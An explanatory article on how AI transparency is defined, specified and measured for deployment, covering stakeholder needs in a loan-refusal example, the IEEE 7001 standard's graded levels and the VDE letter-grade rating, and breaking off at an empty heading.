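# How the transparency of AI systems is specified and measured for deployment

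## What transparency means and what it takes to measure it

Transparency in AI means giving a particular person truthful, relevant information about a system's behaviour and its causes, in a form that person can use. After 2016, governments, companies and professional bodies published dozens of ethics guidelines, most of which called for transparency. Some of those demands have since become law. A smaller number of engineers, standards bodies and researchers have tried to turn the demand into requirements that an organisation can specify before it builds or buys a system and check afterwards. They have produced graded levels of transparency, checklists, scoresheets and indices of what developers disclose. It is less clear how far these tools help someone who has to deploy a system and decide how much transparency is enough.

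### A refused loan

Suppose a bank rejects a person's loan application because of a machine-learning model's score. The applicant wants to know why, and what would secure a loan next time. Information that is useful to someone else may not answer either question. According to *Creation of User Friendly Datasets* (2019), a case study of explanations for loan denials, knowing that this applicant resembles another person the bank refused may help the scientist who built the model to validate it, but the applicant learns almost nothing from it.

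Even explanations meant for the applicant serve different purposes. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes several kinds. An explanation can give the weight of each input, such as that the applicant's age of 55 contributed 40% towards the refusal. It can give a counterfactual, a change in the inputs that would have reversed the result, such as that the applicant would have got the loan at 50 or younger. The applicant can't act on that, but it would be valuable in a complaint of age discrimination. An explanation can also name a step the applicant could take, such as cancelling some credit cards.

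The bank needs more than any of these. According to *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020), it has to be able to explain both how the model works in general and why it produced each score, including the characteristics that counted most against the applicant. If the bank bought the model, the bank is the deployer (the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work) and the seller is the provider (the organisation that develops or markets the system). The bank then depends on the provider for much of what it can tell others about the model.

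A regulator cares less about a single loan refusal than about the lender's overall conduct. *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) analyses a regulator who can obtain only limited information about a credit-scoring model. The regulator does best with a summary that focuses on where its interests and the lender's diverge, rather than the summary that describes the model most accurately on average. If the two disagree about risk, for instance, the variables worth knowing about are those that signal how repayment changes with the economy.

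A court may need material that the applicant never sees. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit rating by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The case reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. The court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss commentary on the ruling, adds that the firm has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. Even if the firm claims business secrecy, it must give information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on each side.

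Applicants, bank staff, regulators and judges are each a stakeholder group, meaning a set of people who need information about a system for the same kind of reason. A system can serve one group well and another not at all, so a buyer learns very little from being told only that it "is transparent".

### One word, many definitions

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines and counted the principles in each. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 of the 84, compared with 68 for justice and fairness. But that count includes explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure. Some guidelines called for disclosing source code, and others for disclosing the use of data, the limits of the system, the person responsible for it, or investments in AI. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly proposed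 audits, while the private sector proposed most of the technical solutions.

*Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022), a later and larger review covering 200 documents, also found agreement on the word "transparency" but disagreement about what it means. Transparency was again the most frequent principle, although it had not been among the top ten in documents from 2014. The review compares two of the definitions. One, from a framework named ARCC, includes audits and an individual's right to know. The other, from a practical guide to responsible AI, calls for people to be able to "look under the hood" and for explanations tailored to each audience, but contains no right, duty or audit. Only 27% of the 200 documents offered any practical tool for carrying out their principles.

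"Transparent" also has an older, opposite meaning in computing. Garcia-Gasulla, Cortés and colleagues (2020) note in *Signs for Ethical AI* that in traditional information technology, a transparent component is one the user does not notice.

Transparency should be distinguished from the related terms explainability, interpretability and openness. Explainability is the part of transparency that makes a system's decisions accessible to non-experts. A model is interpretable if a person can follow how it gets from input to output by looking at its structure. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of the field, gives the example of a sparse decision tree, which is in effect a short series of yes-or-no questions. Openness means publishing the model, including its architecture and its weights (the numbers it acquired in training). *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith,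 Chopra and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this sense. In practice, a model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, anyone may be able to download a large neural network that nobody can interpret, while a bank may keep a simple, interpretable scoring formula secret.

Other writers define these terms differently, and some of their definitions contradict each other. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, a paper on a draft engineering standard, treat explainability as a subset of transparency and tie it to the non-expert, the usage adopted here. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) instead defines transparency as what people without a technical background can understand, and counts reasons as explainable if experts in the subject can follow them. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, place transparency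 under explainability. They later added a footnote correcting their quoted definition of explainability, which the original source gives as a definition of interpretability. *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025) lists interpretability as a component of transparency, just after stating that a system can be transparent but not interpretable.

If a bank's contract requires an "explainable" scoring system, a technical report that only credit-risk specialists can read would satisfy one of these definitions but not another. Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, list seven meanings of transparency from different fields and conclude that policymakers and practitioners often misunderstand each other. Winfield and colleagues doubt that a universal definition is possible and settle for one explicit enough to use within a single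 standard. A deployer who writes a transparency requirement likewise has to define the term in the document.

### Four objects of measurement

Instruments labelled "transparency" can measure different things. Some measure features of the system, such as whether the bank's software prints the main reasons for each refusal or logs the inputs behind every score. An assessor can check these features by running the system.

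Others look at a document about the system, such as a user manual or a model card, a short summary in which developers state a model's intended uses and limits. An assessor can check that the document exists and covers the right subjects without using the product. It is much harder to check from outside whether the contents are true.

A third group of instruments covers what a developer publishes in general about its training data, testing and policies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, for example, has used 100 questions since 2023 to score developers of foundation models (large models on which other firms build products). A developer's good score is little help to the bank in judging a particular credit-scoring product that another firm has built on the developer's model.

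Finally, an instrument can measure what a person understands after receiving the information. This requires testing people, because inspecting software or documents can't reveal what they understood. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (2025), a scheme for rating how trustworthy an AI system is, treats transparency as the user's ability to understand and predict the system, so its highest level requires tests with end users.

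A single scale can mix these objects. In the draft standard that Winfield and colleagues describe, the lowest level for users of a robot requires a document, the manual, while a higher level requires a feature, a function that answers the question "why did you just do that?" The assessor checks only whether each item is present, so a high level is not evidence that any user has understood the robot.

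### Specification, assessment and scores

A transparency specification defines, before or during design, the transparency a system must provide to each stakeholder group. The bank might require its supplier to give every refused applicant the three main reasons in plain language, and to give auditors a complete record of each score. A transparency assessment checks an existing system and records the transparency it provides to each group, with the evidence. An assessor would submit test applications, read the refusal letters and try to reconstruct a few scores from the log. Specifying transparency early matters because some kinds are hard to add later. If the designers left out the log, for example, no assessment can recover last year's inputs.

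Both tasks need units, such as indicators. An indicator is a single question with a fixed scoring rule, such as "Does the refusal letter state the main reasons?", scored 1 for yes and 0 for no. Designers of an index combine many indicators into a score. Simple addition gives every question the same weight, so a missing contact address lowers the score as much as a missing account of the training data.

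A transparency level is a step on a graded scale, defined by a property that the system or its documents must have. For the bank's applicants, level 1 might be notice that a model took part in the decision, level 2 the main reasons for the decision, and level 3 the changes that would have reversed it. The scale is ordinal, meaning that its steps have an order but no fixed distance between them. Moving from level 1 to level 2 may be worth far more to an applicant than moving from level 2 to level 3, even though each is an increase of one level. For the same reason, an average of levels has no clear meaning, so a system at level 1 for applicants and level 3 for regulators cannot be described as level 2 overall.

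An instrument is valid if it measures what its makers say it measures. A designer might count the facts in a refusal letter and present the total as a measure of how well applicants can judge the decision. An experiment with 8,860 adults gives reason to doubt that measure. In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from the UK's financial regulator, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) report that participants who learned more about a credit algorithm's inner workings felt more confident but were worse on average at judging its decisions.

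A measure is reliable if different assessors, or the same assessor on two occasions, reach the same result. Two people may well disagree about whether a refusal letter is "clear", but they will agree about whether it contains a telephone number. To classify their 200 guidelines consistently, Corrêa and colleagues had one team member review every document after ten researchers had made a first pass. This made the coding more uniform, but it could not show whether a second reviewer would have reached the same classifications. A reliable measure is also not necessarily valid. Any two assessors can agree on the number of pages in a manual, but that does not make page count a valid measure of transparency.

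### Reasons to measure, and an objection

People measure transparency mainly for two purposes. One is to hold someone to a requirement. A bank whose contract says only that the system "shall be transparent" will struggle to prove a breach, but if the contract requires a list of reasons, the bank can easily show that the list is missing. A yes-or-no test with agreed evidence is enough for this purpose, and it hardly matters whether anyone else uses the same test.

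The other reason to measure transparency is to compare systems, or to follow one system over time. A buyer with two offers needs both suppliers to be asked the same questions and scored in the same way, so reliability matters more. People comparing systems also tend to want a single number, which can lead them to do arithmetic that ordinal scales do not support. For these reasons, an instrument that works well in a contract may be poor at ranking systems.

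Critics object that disclosure alone does not produce understanding or accountability. Górski argues that technical explanations of credit decisions often leave consumers with nothing they can act on. He calls this a "regulatory fiction", in which a firm formally complies with transparency rules but the customer gains nothing of substance. He proposes that lenders also give a legal justification for the decision. Mei and colleagues point out that disclosure rules cannot guarantee that information is useful or understandable, and that too much information can overload readers. Smith and colleagues argue that accountability also requires an audience able to engage critically with what a company discloses. A company can also protect its position by publishing more than outsiders can absorb.

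The objection applies most strongly to instruments that score documents and general disclosures, and much less to tests of what people understand. Disclosure still seems necessary for accountability, though far from sufficient. Winfield and colleagues hold that accountability is impossible without adequate transparency. The refused applicant, for example, cannot contest the decision without knowing its grounds. More disclosure is not always better, because it can expose personal data or help an attacker. A deployer has to decide how much disclosure each group needs, because a score does not determine this.

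### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on whether these instruments work is uneven. Worked cases show how a scheme applies to a real or invented system, but the people applying the scheme often also designed it. Audits of published documents show what developers disclose, but not whether anyone uses it. Audits of deployed products and public registers come closer to what customers or citizens actually encounter. Experiments can test understanding directly, though usually under artificial conditions. Surveys and interviews record what designers, users and policymakers want and what they believe they are getting, which may differ from what they actually get. Comparisons with legal texts show where an instrument's requirements match a deployer's duties, but a match does not prove that the people affected are better informed.

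## The IEEE 7001 standard and its levels for five groups of people

IEEE 7001 is an engineering standard that divides transparency into graded levels, with a separate scale for each of five groups of people. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, authorised the project in December 2016. It approved the standard on 8 December 2021 and published it on 4 March 2022 (IEEE, 2022). The roboticist Alan Winfield chaired the working group. In July 2021, Winfield and colleagues described the draft, then numbered P7001, and the reasoning behind it. Their paper gives the levels for users and accident investigators in a shortened form that applies only to robots, and the standard's final wording differs from the paper's in places.

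The standard covers far more than robots. Its drafters define an autonomous system as one that can make decisions itself in response to some input, with varying degrees of human involvement. This includes driverless cars, care robots, chatbots, medical diagnosis software and the credit-scoring model behind the refused loan. IEEE's published scope statement singles out systems that can cause harm, and it counts psychological, economic and reputational harm as well as injury. The scope includes training data and the way a system's parts interact, but not what one system discloses to another.

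"Designers" are meant to apply the standard, and IEEE defines that word broadly. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) reports that the term includes operators, maintainers and the people who buy systems for organisations that deploy them. A bank that buys a scoring model from a supplier is therefore a "designer" of it.

### "Honest" and "meaningful"

The draft defines transparency as "the transfer of information from an autonomous system or its designers ...". The information must be honest, concern the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and reach the stakeholder at a level of abstraction and in a form meaningful to them.

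Winfield and colleagues included "honest" to rule out anything false or deceptive. Suppose the bank's letter gives the applicant's income as the reason when the model in fact marked the application down for its postcode. Even if the letter is prompt and clearly written, it provides no transparency under this definition. A letter that names a real but trivial factor and omits the decisive one is a harder case, because every sentence in it is true. The final text replaces "honest" with "truthful", which on its own might permit such a letter. But the definition that Schor and colleagues reproduce also says that a discloser "should" avoid information that is "technically true" but framed to mislead, and in a standard "should" is weaker than "shall".

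"Meaningful" ties the definition to the person receiving the information. The word also helps prevent overload, since an applicant can't use a 400-page technical file, but the definition has no separate condition on quantity. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022), a proposal for how to argue that a system is ethically acceptable, adopts a matching definition but also requires the discloser to communicate the right amount of information, partly because too much can distract attention from a developer's bad intentions.

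These conditions are stricter than the tests that follow from them, most of which check only that an item is present. To determine whether the bank also meets the definition, an assessor has to check the content separately, for example by comparing a sample of refusal letters with the logged scores.

### Users

The standard divides its five groups into non-experts (users, and the general public including bystanders) and experts (safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses). Users need to know what a system is doing and why, so that they can predict it and trust it to the right degree. Winfield and colleagues give the example of a frail person with a care robot, who might first want to know why it has just moved, and later what it would do if they fell or forgot their medicine.

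The table shows the robot version from the 2021 paper next to the general wording that Schor and colleagues give. They took their wording from the August 2021 draft of the standard and found no significant changes relevant to their study in the version IEEE published.

| Level | 2021 paper, robots only | General wording of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Little or no transparency |
| 1 | A user manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | Accessible information, including scenarios and general principles of operation |
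| 2 | The manual in the form of an interactive visualisation or simulation | Interactive training material |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function, with a written or spoken answer | A function that gives a brief, immediate explanation of the latest activity |
| 4 | A "what would you do if … ?" function | A function that gives a brief, immediate explanation of the activity in a given situation |
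| 5 | Not defined | A continuous explanation of behaviour that adapts to the user's needs and context |

The general wording suits software better. A lender would not expect loan applicants to read a manual, but it can publish a page on how it scores applications (level 1), give reasons for a particular refusal (level 3) and let people see how a smaller loan would have fared (level 4). However, the general wording is less precise, because "activity in a given situation" could mean a hypothetical case or a past one, whereas "What would you do if … ?" clearly refers to a hypothetical case.

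The standard also defines users broadly, including both people who interact with a system only briefly and people who work with it every day. At the bank, the applicant and the loan officer are both users, but they have different questions. One of the standard's appendices covers a credit-scoring system and treats the loan applicants as the users, so a bank that follows it would still have to decide what its staff need.

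### The public, certifiers and lawyers

Bystanders have not chosen to deal with the system and may not realise that they are. At level 1, the system must therefore be hard to mistake for anything other than an autonomous system and must identify itself at the start of an interaction. The drafters took this rule from an earlier proposal for a "Turing Red Flag" law, named after the red flag that a person once had to carry in front of a motor car. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data the system collects. For a cleaning robot in a hospital, level 2 would mean visible cues to where the sensors are and a public account of what the robot stores and why. Winfield and colleagues also want people to understand these machines in general through science cafés, documentaries and sober journalism, which no supplier can build into a product.

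Safety certifiers need evidence for both verification ("is this system right?") and validation ("is this the right system?"). At the lowest level, the designer must document how the system was verified and validated, including at least a technical specification. Level 3 adds a high-level model or simulation of the system. Higher levels may require the source code and everything else the certifier needs to repeat the tests, such as the benchmarks. For a system that learns, this includes details of where the training data came from and what it contains. The amount of evidence a certifier should demand depends on the stakes, so an autopilot needs far more than software that recommends music.

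Lawyers and expert witnesses use the information given to the other groups, especially the findings of accident investigators. The levels for lawyers and expert witnesses concern the company more than the product. In the drafters' examples, level 1 is a certified quality management system under the international standard ISO 9001. Level 2 is an ethical risk assessment that lawyers can see, level 3 is a set of ethical governance processes, and level 4 is a complete audit trail for all of these.

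Some of these levels fit the standard's own definition of transparency rather loosely. An ISO 9001 certificate contains nothing about why a model refused a particular loan, and a robot that identifies itself as a robot hasn't explained any of its actions. Both can be useful, but a supplier could score respectably for lawyers and for the public without revealing anything about what caused its system's decisions.

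### Accident investigators and the event data recorder

The levels for investigators are more concrete because they are modelled on the flight data recorders that aircraft have carried since 1958. Winfield and colleagues credit air accident investigation with much of the safety record of modern airlines. They consider an event data recorder, the equivalent device for other machines, essential in autonomous systems. The second column below gives the levels for robots from their paper, and the third illustrates what investigators could learn at each level if a care robot knocked a resident over.

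| Level | What the robot must have | What an investigator could find out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | What witnesses remember |
| 1 | A device that records the surroundings before and during an accident, for playback | What the scene looked like |
| 2 | A dated and timed log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs | Whether the sensors picked up the resident, and what the motors did |
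| 3 | As level 2, but in line with an open or industry standard, and with high-level decisions logged | That the robot had decided to go to the kitchen |
| 4 | As level 3, with the reasons for those decisions | That it was going because someone had asked for water |
| 5 | As level 4, with tools to help investigators visualise the log | The whole sequence, in a form they can replay |

Level 2 would not have been technically difficult in 2021, though many robots lacked it. Level 4 is much harder, because the logger needs access to processes inside the control system that a robot's programming interface does not normally expose. A care home can mount a camera on a robot it has bought, but only the manufacturer can provide a record of why the robot acted as it did, so the care home should ask for one before signing the contract.

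These levels are cumulative, so a robot has to meet each one before it can claim the next. Level 3 requires the log to follow an existing standard, but Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that no such standard then existed for robots in general. On a strict reading, a robot that recorded every decision and the reason for it in its maker's own format could not get past level 2.

Standards covered cars better, with a closed industry standard for recorders and IEEE 1616, which IEEE revised in 2021. But the recorders in use were still too simple. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, investigators could learn from the recorders in driverless cars what had gone wrong but not why, and in many cases they had the data only because someone had shared it voluntarily.

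To fill the gap for robots, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a first draft of an open standard for a recorder. The recorder stores one record about the robot (including the name and contact details of the person responsible for it), one record about the log itself, and as many records of the robot's operation as will fit. When the memory is full, the newest record overwrites the oldest. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect what the robot does.

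The draft recorder standard has a field for each decision and its reason, which levels 3 and 4 of IEEE 7001 require. But that field is optional, as are nearly all the others in the operational records, so a manufacturer could comply fully with the recorder standard, leave decisions out and miss level 3. A buyer who wants the reasons has to request that field specifically.

The length of the recording also matters, but the shortened levels set no minimum. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) puts a flight recorder's memory at 17 to 25 hours and a car recorder's at as little as 30 seconds. Thirty seconds may be enough to investigate a collision, but not a care robot that has been giving someone poor advice for a week, and a bank might need its records for years.

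### How the drafters built the scale

IEEE standards either offer guidance or set requirements, and the working group chose requirements. It therefore needed a way to measure transparency, which, unlike energy consumption, is not a physical quantity. Each level describes a qualitative property, and the assessor decides only whether that property is demonstrably present. The drafters argue that this is reasonable because the differences between levels are real. For example, an investigator may be unable to discover anything about an accident or may be able to reconstruct it second by second, and thresholds can be set between these extremes.

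Assessors will probably agree more easily on whether a system has a piece of equipment, such as a data logger, than on whether a web page counts as "accessible information". The 2021 paper reports no trial in which separate assessors applied the levels to the same system, so the scale's reliability is an open question.

The drafters chose five steps as a compromise between a finer scale and levels that were each discernibly different from the one below.

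The working group set the levels to push designers beyond the good practice of the day, because a standard that only described that practice would give most well-designed systems high scores and change nothing. Level 1 is roughly what one would expect of a well-designed product in 2021, or what its maker could easily add. The higher levels go progressively further, in some cases into unfinished research. The group took account of likely advances in the near and medium term but left out remote possibilities such as machine consciousness.

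The two accounts of the standard are in some tension. Winfield and colleagues placed user levels 3 and 4 beyond the state of the art in robotics, while the text that Schor and colleagues quote describes every level as "technically feasible". Both can be true if "feasible" means that a research group could do it. But somebody drafting a tender needs to know what suppliers can deliver this year, and the level numbers don't show that. The difficulty of reaching a level also changes over time. A language model can now produce a fluent answer to "why did you just do that?", so a function that was once a research problem has become easy and inexpensive to include. Checking that the function is present won't establish whether its answers are true.

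The levels build on each other for investigators and most of the other groups, but not for users. A designer may offer users an interactive guide in place of a manual, or a "why" function without either. Level 4 for investigators therefore includes every lower level, whereas level 4 for users means only that the system can answer "what if" questions. For this reason, the drafters list every user level that a system meets, such as "1, 2", and a buyer should insist on the same list.

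### Specification, assessment and the choice of level

Under the standard, a System Transparency Specification lists the level required for each of the five groups, with the reasons, and a System Transparency Assessment lists the levels a system has reached, with the evidence. Winfield and colleagues illustrate the specification with an imaginary cleaning robot and the assessment with an imaginary robot toy.

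The column for reasons is the most useful part of the specification because it can also explain why the designer left a level out. For loan applicants, the bank might require levels 1 and 3, so that anyone can read how the scoring works and each applicant learns the reasons for their own result. It might leave out level 2, reasoning that few people will take a training course to apply for one loan. An auditor or a consumer group can then challenge that reasoning, which they could not do if the bank had published only a score.

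The bank still has to choose its levels. For that, the drafters refer designers to an ethical risk assessment and name BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots first published in 2016. As Robohub's *RoboTed* (2020) explains, safety engineers already have a method for finding physical hazards, and ethical risk assessment extends it to ethical ones. The summary in StandICT.eu's *Robots and robotic devices* describes ethical hazards as broader than physical ones, because most physical hazards also create psychological hazards through fear and stress. BS 8611 then offers ways to remove or reduce each risk. The method has had some use on real machines. *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, by McGinn, Scott and colleagues, combined it with another planning tool.

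In practice, the designer drafts a transparency specification, turns it into a product specification, assesses the ethical risks of that product, and repeats these steps until the results are consistent. Sometimes a hazard shows which level is needed. For the robot toy, the assessors noticed that nobody could investigate an accident without a log, so they recommended a data recorder, which takes the toy to level 2 for investigators.

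Most hazards don't indicate a level so clearly. Suppose the bank finds a moderate risk that its model treats some group of applicants unfairly. It clearly needs a log, but it is unclear whether the log must include reasons (level 4) or only inputs and scores. Winfield and colleagues say only that they expect safety-critical systems to need higher levels than others. Their paper has no table that converts the severity of a risk into a level, so two careful assessors could agree on every risk and still specify different levels. A bank would also have to adapt the method before using it, because BS 8611 is a guide for robots, whereas IEEE 7001 extends to software.

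IEEE 7001 covers both autopilots and music recommendations and could hardly set the right transparency level for each in advance, so the deployer still has to choose the level.

### What "compliant" means

Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches at least level 1 for at least one group. This is a very low bar. If each group's result is a single number from 0 to 5, there are 6⁵ = 7,776 possible sets of results, and all of them comply except zero for every group. A supplier could publish a page about how its credit model works, keep no log, show certifiers nothing, and still truthfully advertise the product as compliant.

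Winfield and colleagues warn that a bare statement of compliance would be misleading, and say that compliance should be reported with the full assessment for each group. They accept that the minimum might be adequate for some harmless product with a narrow use, but add that a system which fails to reach level 1 "for any stakeholder group" is unlikely to be transparent enough. The phrase is ambiguous. It either describes a system that reaches level 1 for no group, which repeats the compliance rule, or one that misses level 1 for even one group. On the second reading, the drafters' real minimum is level 1 for all five groups, which is much more demanding and a more sensible starting point for a contract.

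Averaging the five results would hide how easily a system can be investigated. A credit-scoring system at level 5 for users and the public and level 0 for the three expert groups would average 2, and so would one at level 2 for all five groups. The first keeps applicants informed throughout the application process, but if one of them sues, the bank has no log to examine and no documents to give the court. The second tells applicants less but is much easier to investigate.

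The same level number also means different things for different groups. Level 2 means training material for users and an ethical risk assessment for lawyers. Reporting only the lowest of the five results would expose a gap, but it would also penalize a system for lacking something that nobody in its setting needs. The standard's drafters treat the groups as independent and do not expect a system to reach similar levels in each.

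### Limits the drafters admit

Winfield and colleagues believed they were writing the first standard on transparency. The field was so young that they found it hard to judge what was practical to require, let alone what would become practical during the standard's lifetime. Deep neural networks were the hardest case, because many people want to use them even though few can explain them.

The working group also disagreed about what transparency consists of. Raw information, such as a log, is hard for most people to use. Interpreted information, such as an explanation, is easier to use, but the system that generates it may introduce errors or bias. It was unclear whether a neural network is transparent if an expert can inspect every part of it and still not understand how the whole behaves. The group had trouble choosing the best medium, since a diagram or an alarm sometimes works better than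 text. It also could not always foresee why a stakeholder would want the information, which made it difficult to say what a designer should provide or how to test it.

The drafters note from earlier research that explanations can make people too confident in a system. Disclosure can also conflict with security, which often depends first on secrecy, and with privacy, as when a toy's explanation of its behaviour reveals something about the child who owns it. The drafters advise designers to tie transparency specifications closely to their information security standards. In the standard's scenario on medical decision support, an assessor verifies that the system encrypts patient information and exposes it only to a fixed list of providers.

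The drafters concede that the standard contains no detailed advice on how to build what it requires, and that several of the higher levels depend on techniques that were not ready for use, including methods for verifying systems that learn. Most of the designers Schor and colleagues interviewed similarly doubted that the user levels were specific enough to act on.

The drafters argue that an assessment is worth having even when the result is poor, and perhaps most of all then. If a machine-learning system scores 0 for investigators, its buyer learns of a gap that the supplier's marketing would not have mentioned. This is a persuasive argument for using the standard to find gaps and make a supplier commit to filling them. It gives much less support to the claim in the standard's statement of purpose that the levels are "measurable", because a checklist would be enough to find a missing log,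 without a five-step scale.

### Revisions, offshoots and certification

IEEE intended 7001 as an "umbrella" standard. Winfield and colleagues hoped others would write versions for particular fields, such as vehicles or healthcare, numbered 7001.1, 7001.2 and so on. These would keep the general definitions and make them more precise for each field. They listed the appearance of such versions, along with the standard's use on real systems, as signs of its success.

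There is little sign so far of versions of the standard for particular fields. In December 2025 IEEE listed no active projects for the working group, although a different group could take up a version for its own field. The standard itself had not changed. In June 2026 the online shop of ANSI, the American standards institute, showed no amendments or corrections to the IEEE text, and in August 2026 another catalogue still listed it as active and current. IEEE retires standards that go ten years without a revision, so this one has until about the end of 2031 to be revised.

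IEEE certifies AI systems through a separate programme, CertifAIEd, which assesses them for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy and awards a mark to those that pass. IEEE says the 7001 standard "complements" this programme, but CertifAIEd has its own transparency criteria, which a separate group of volunteer experts developed under Eleanor Watson, who also contributed to 7001 (IEEE, 2022). A CertifAIEd mark is therefore no substitute for a 7001 assessment. A deployer who wants to know a system's levels for each of the five groups has to ask the supplier for a 7001 assessment or carry one out.

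## Other rating scales, checklists and taxonomies

IEEE 7001 gives a system a separate result for each group of people. Other schemes average many grades, list subjects that documents should cover, provide questions for an organisation to ask itself, or assess the mechanisms a system has for explaining its output. There is no way to convert a result from one scheme to another, so a bank that asks three suppliers for "a transparency rating" may get three answers it can't compare.

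### Letter grades from A to G

VDE, the German association for electrical, electronic and information technologies, modelled its rating of AI products on the energy labels on household appliances (VDE, 2022). Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022) set out the method in *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, which VDE published as VDE SPEC 90012. A product gets a letter from A (best) to G (worst) for each of five values: transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. The letters are not combined into an overall grade. Hallensleben (2023), who led the project, shows a sample description with an A for privacy, a D for transparency and a B for fairness, so a buyer can see that the product protects data well but is less transparent.

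The specification breaks transparency down in stages because it has no measurable quantity like the electricity use behind an energy label. It uses the VCIO model (values, criteria, indicators, observables), which the AI Ethics Impact Group had applied to AI in a 2020 report. A value, such as transparency, is a general concern. Criteria define what fulfils or violates the value. Indicators are questions that help an assessor judge whether a product meets a criterion. Observables are the possible answers, each describing something an assessor can find in the product, its documents or the way its developer worked.

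No stage follows logically from the one above it, and the AI Ethics Impact Group acknowledged that people have to make value judgements throughout, including when deciding what deserves an A. For VDE SPEC 90012, those people were the authors and 17 other experts, from companies such as BASF, Siemens and SAP and from universities and other organisations. VDE did not publish a draft of the specification beforehand.

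Transparency has four criteria and twelve indicators. The data set criterion covers records of the data's origin and characteristics. The operation criterion covers technical documentation, such as the model's architecture and its expected inputs and outputs. The intelligibility criterion covers explanations, and the accessibility criterion covers who can examine the system, its data, its documentation and the names of its inputs.

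One of the intelligibility indicators asks how explainable the system is, and it has a description for every letter:

- **A:** an interface gives details of the decision process, and a person can follow the system's whole logic.
- **B:** there is a similar interface, but a person can follow only the reasons for a single decision.
- **C:** the interface picks out the most relevant inputs and shows roughly how they interact.
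- **D:** only experts can interpret the system, and only after the event.
- **E:** the experts first have to adapt their methods to the particular model.
- **F:** the model is comprehensible only in theory.
- **G:** there is no known way to interpret it.

The assessor rates a criterion by converting its indicators' letter grades to scores from 0 for A to 6 for G, averaging the scores, rounding the result and converting it back to a letter. The table applies this method to the intelligibility of an imaginary credit-scoring product.

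| Indicator | What the assessor finds | Letter | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | The supplier compared several models, documented the comparison and used the most intelligible one that could do the job | A | 0 |
| Degree of explainability | The interface shows the main factors in a score and roughly how they interact | C | 2 |
| Interface for users | The explanations on screen are not designed for any particular group of staff | G | 6 |
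| Explanations for affected people | The supplier tested the explanations with loan applicants and used their feedback | A | 0 |

The scores add up to 8, and 8 divided by 4 is 2, so the product gets a C for intelligibility. The C doesn't show that the loan officers' interface has a G, the worst possible grade. Swapping the last two letters, so that the applicants had the G, would also give a C.

The assessor then averages the four criteria in the same way. If the product gets an A for its data documentation, an A for its operating documentation and a C for accessibility, the scores are 0, 0, 2 and 2. Their average is 1, so the product can advertise a B for transparency.

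This arithmetic treats an ordinal scale as if its steps were equal. A system moves from G to F on explainability by being comprehensible in theory, and from C to B by giving a person the reasons for a particular decision, but each move improves the score by one point. The other eleven transparency indicators have only four to six descriptions for the seven letters, so their steps are even less regular.

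The weights are also rather odd. All four criteria count equally, but two have two indicators and two have four. Rounding aside, an indicator about the data's origin therefore counts for an eighth of the transparency grade, while the one about explanations for affected people counts for a sixteenth. There is no obvious reason for a refused applicant to care twice as much about the data's origin as about an explanation.

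Even the rounding rule is ambiguous. Hauschke and Hildebrandt round averages "to the next integer" and give an example in which 0.5 becomes 1, which fits both ordinary rounding and always rounding up. Three As and a B average 0.25, which is an A under ordinary rounding but a B if averages are always rounded up, so two assessors who agreed on every indicator could still report different grades.

The specification uses "negative anchors" to keep a good average from hiding a serious failure. A G on an indicator marked this way makes the whole criterion a G. An A on a "positive anchor" makes the whole criterion an A. None of the four intelligibility indicators is either kind of anchor. A bank that considers explanations for applicants essential could treat that indicator as a negative anchor in its own tender, but the result would no longer be a standard VDE rating.

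If a product has several parts, the worst-documented part determines the letter for each indicator. For example, a supplier that trained its model on two data sets and documented only one of them well gets the letter for the other. A firm that makes only a component can show that it meets the indicators that apply to it, and the firm that builds the component into a product can use those results without checking them again. This saves work, but a bank that buys the product then relies on a check that neither it nor its direct supplier carried out.

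Hauschke and Hildebrandt set no minimum grade, leaving companies, users and governments to set their own thresholds. They describe the rating as independent of the risk a product poses, so a B means the same for a music recommender as for a credit model. This helps buyers compare products, but they can't tell from the grade alone whether a B is enough.

Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, call the AI Ethics Impact Group's approach "deterministic". They arrange values in a circle, with privacy opposite explainability to show the tension between them, and want people with different interests to negotiate such conflicts for each system. The criticism is a little harsh on the original model, which allows for conflicts between values and for a balance that depends on the application. It applies better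 to the finished specification, which gives assessors fixed letters and weights and gives the people affected by a product no say in either. But a buyer comparing twenty products probably doesn't have time for a negotiation over each one.

### A common vocabulary

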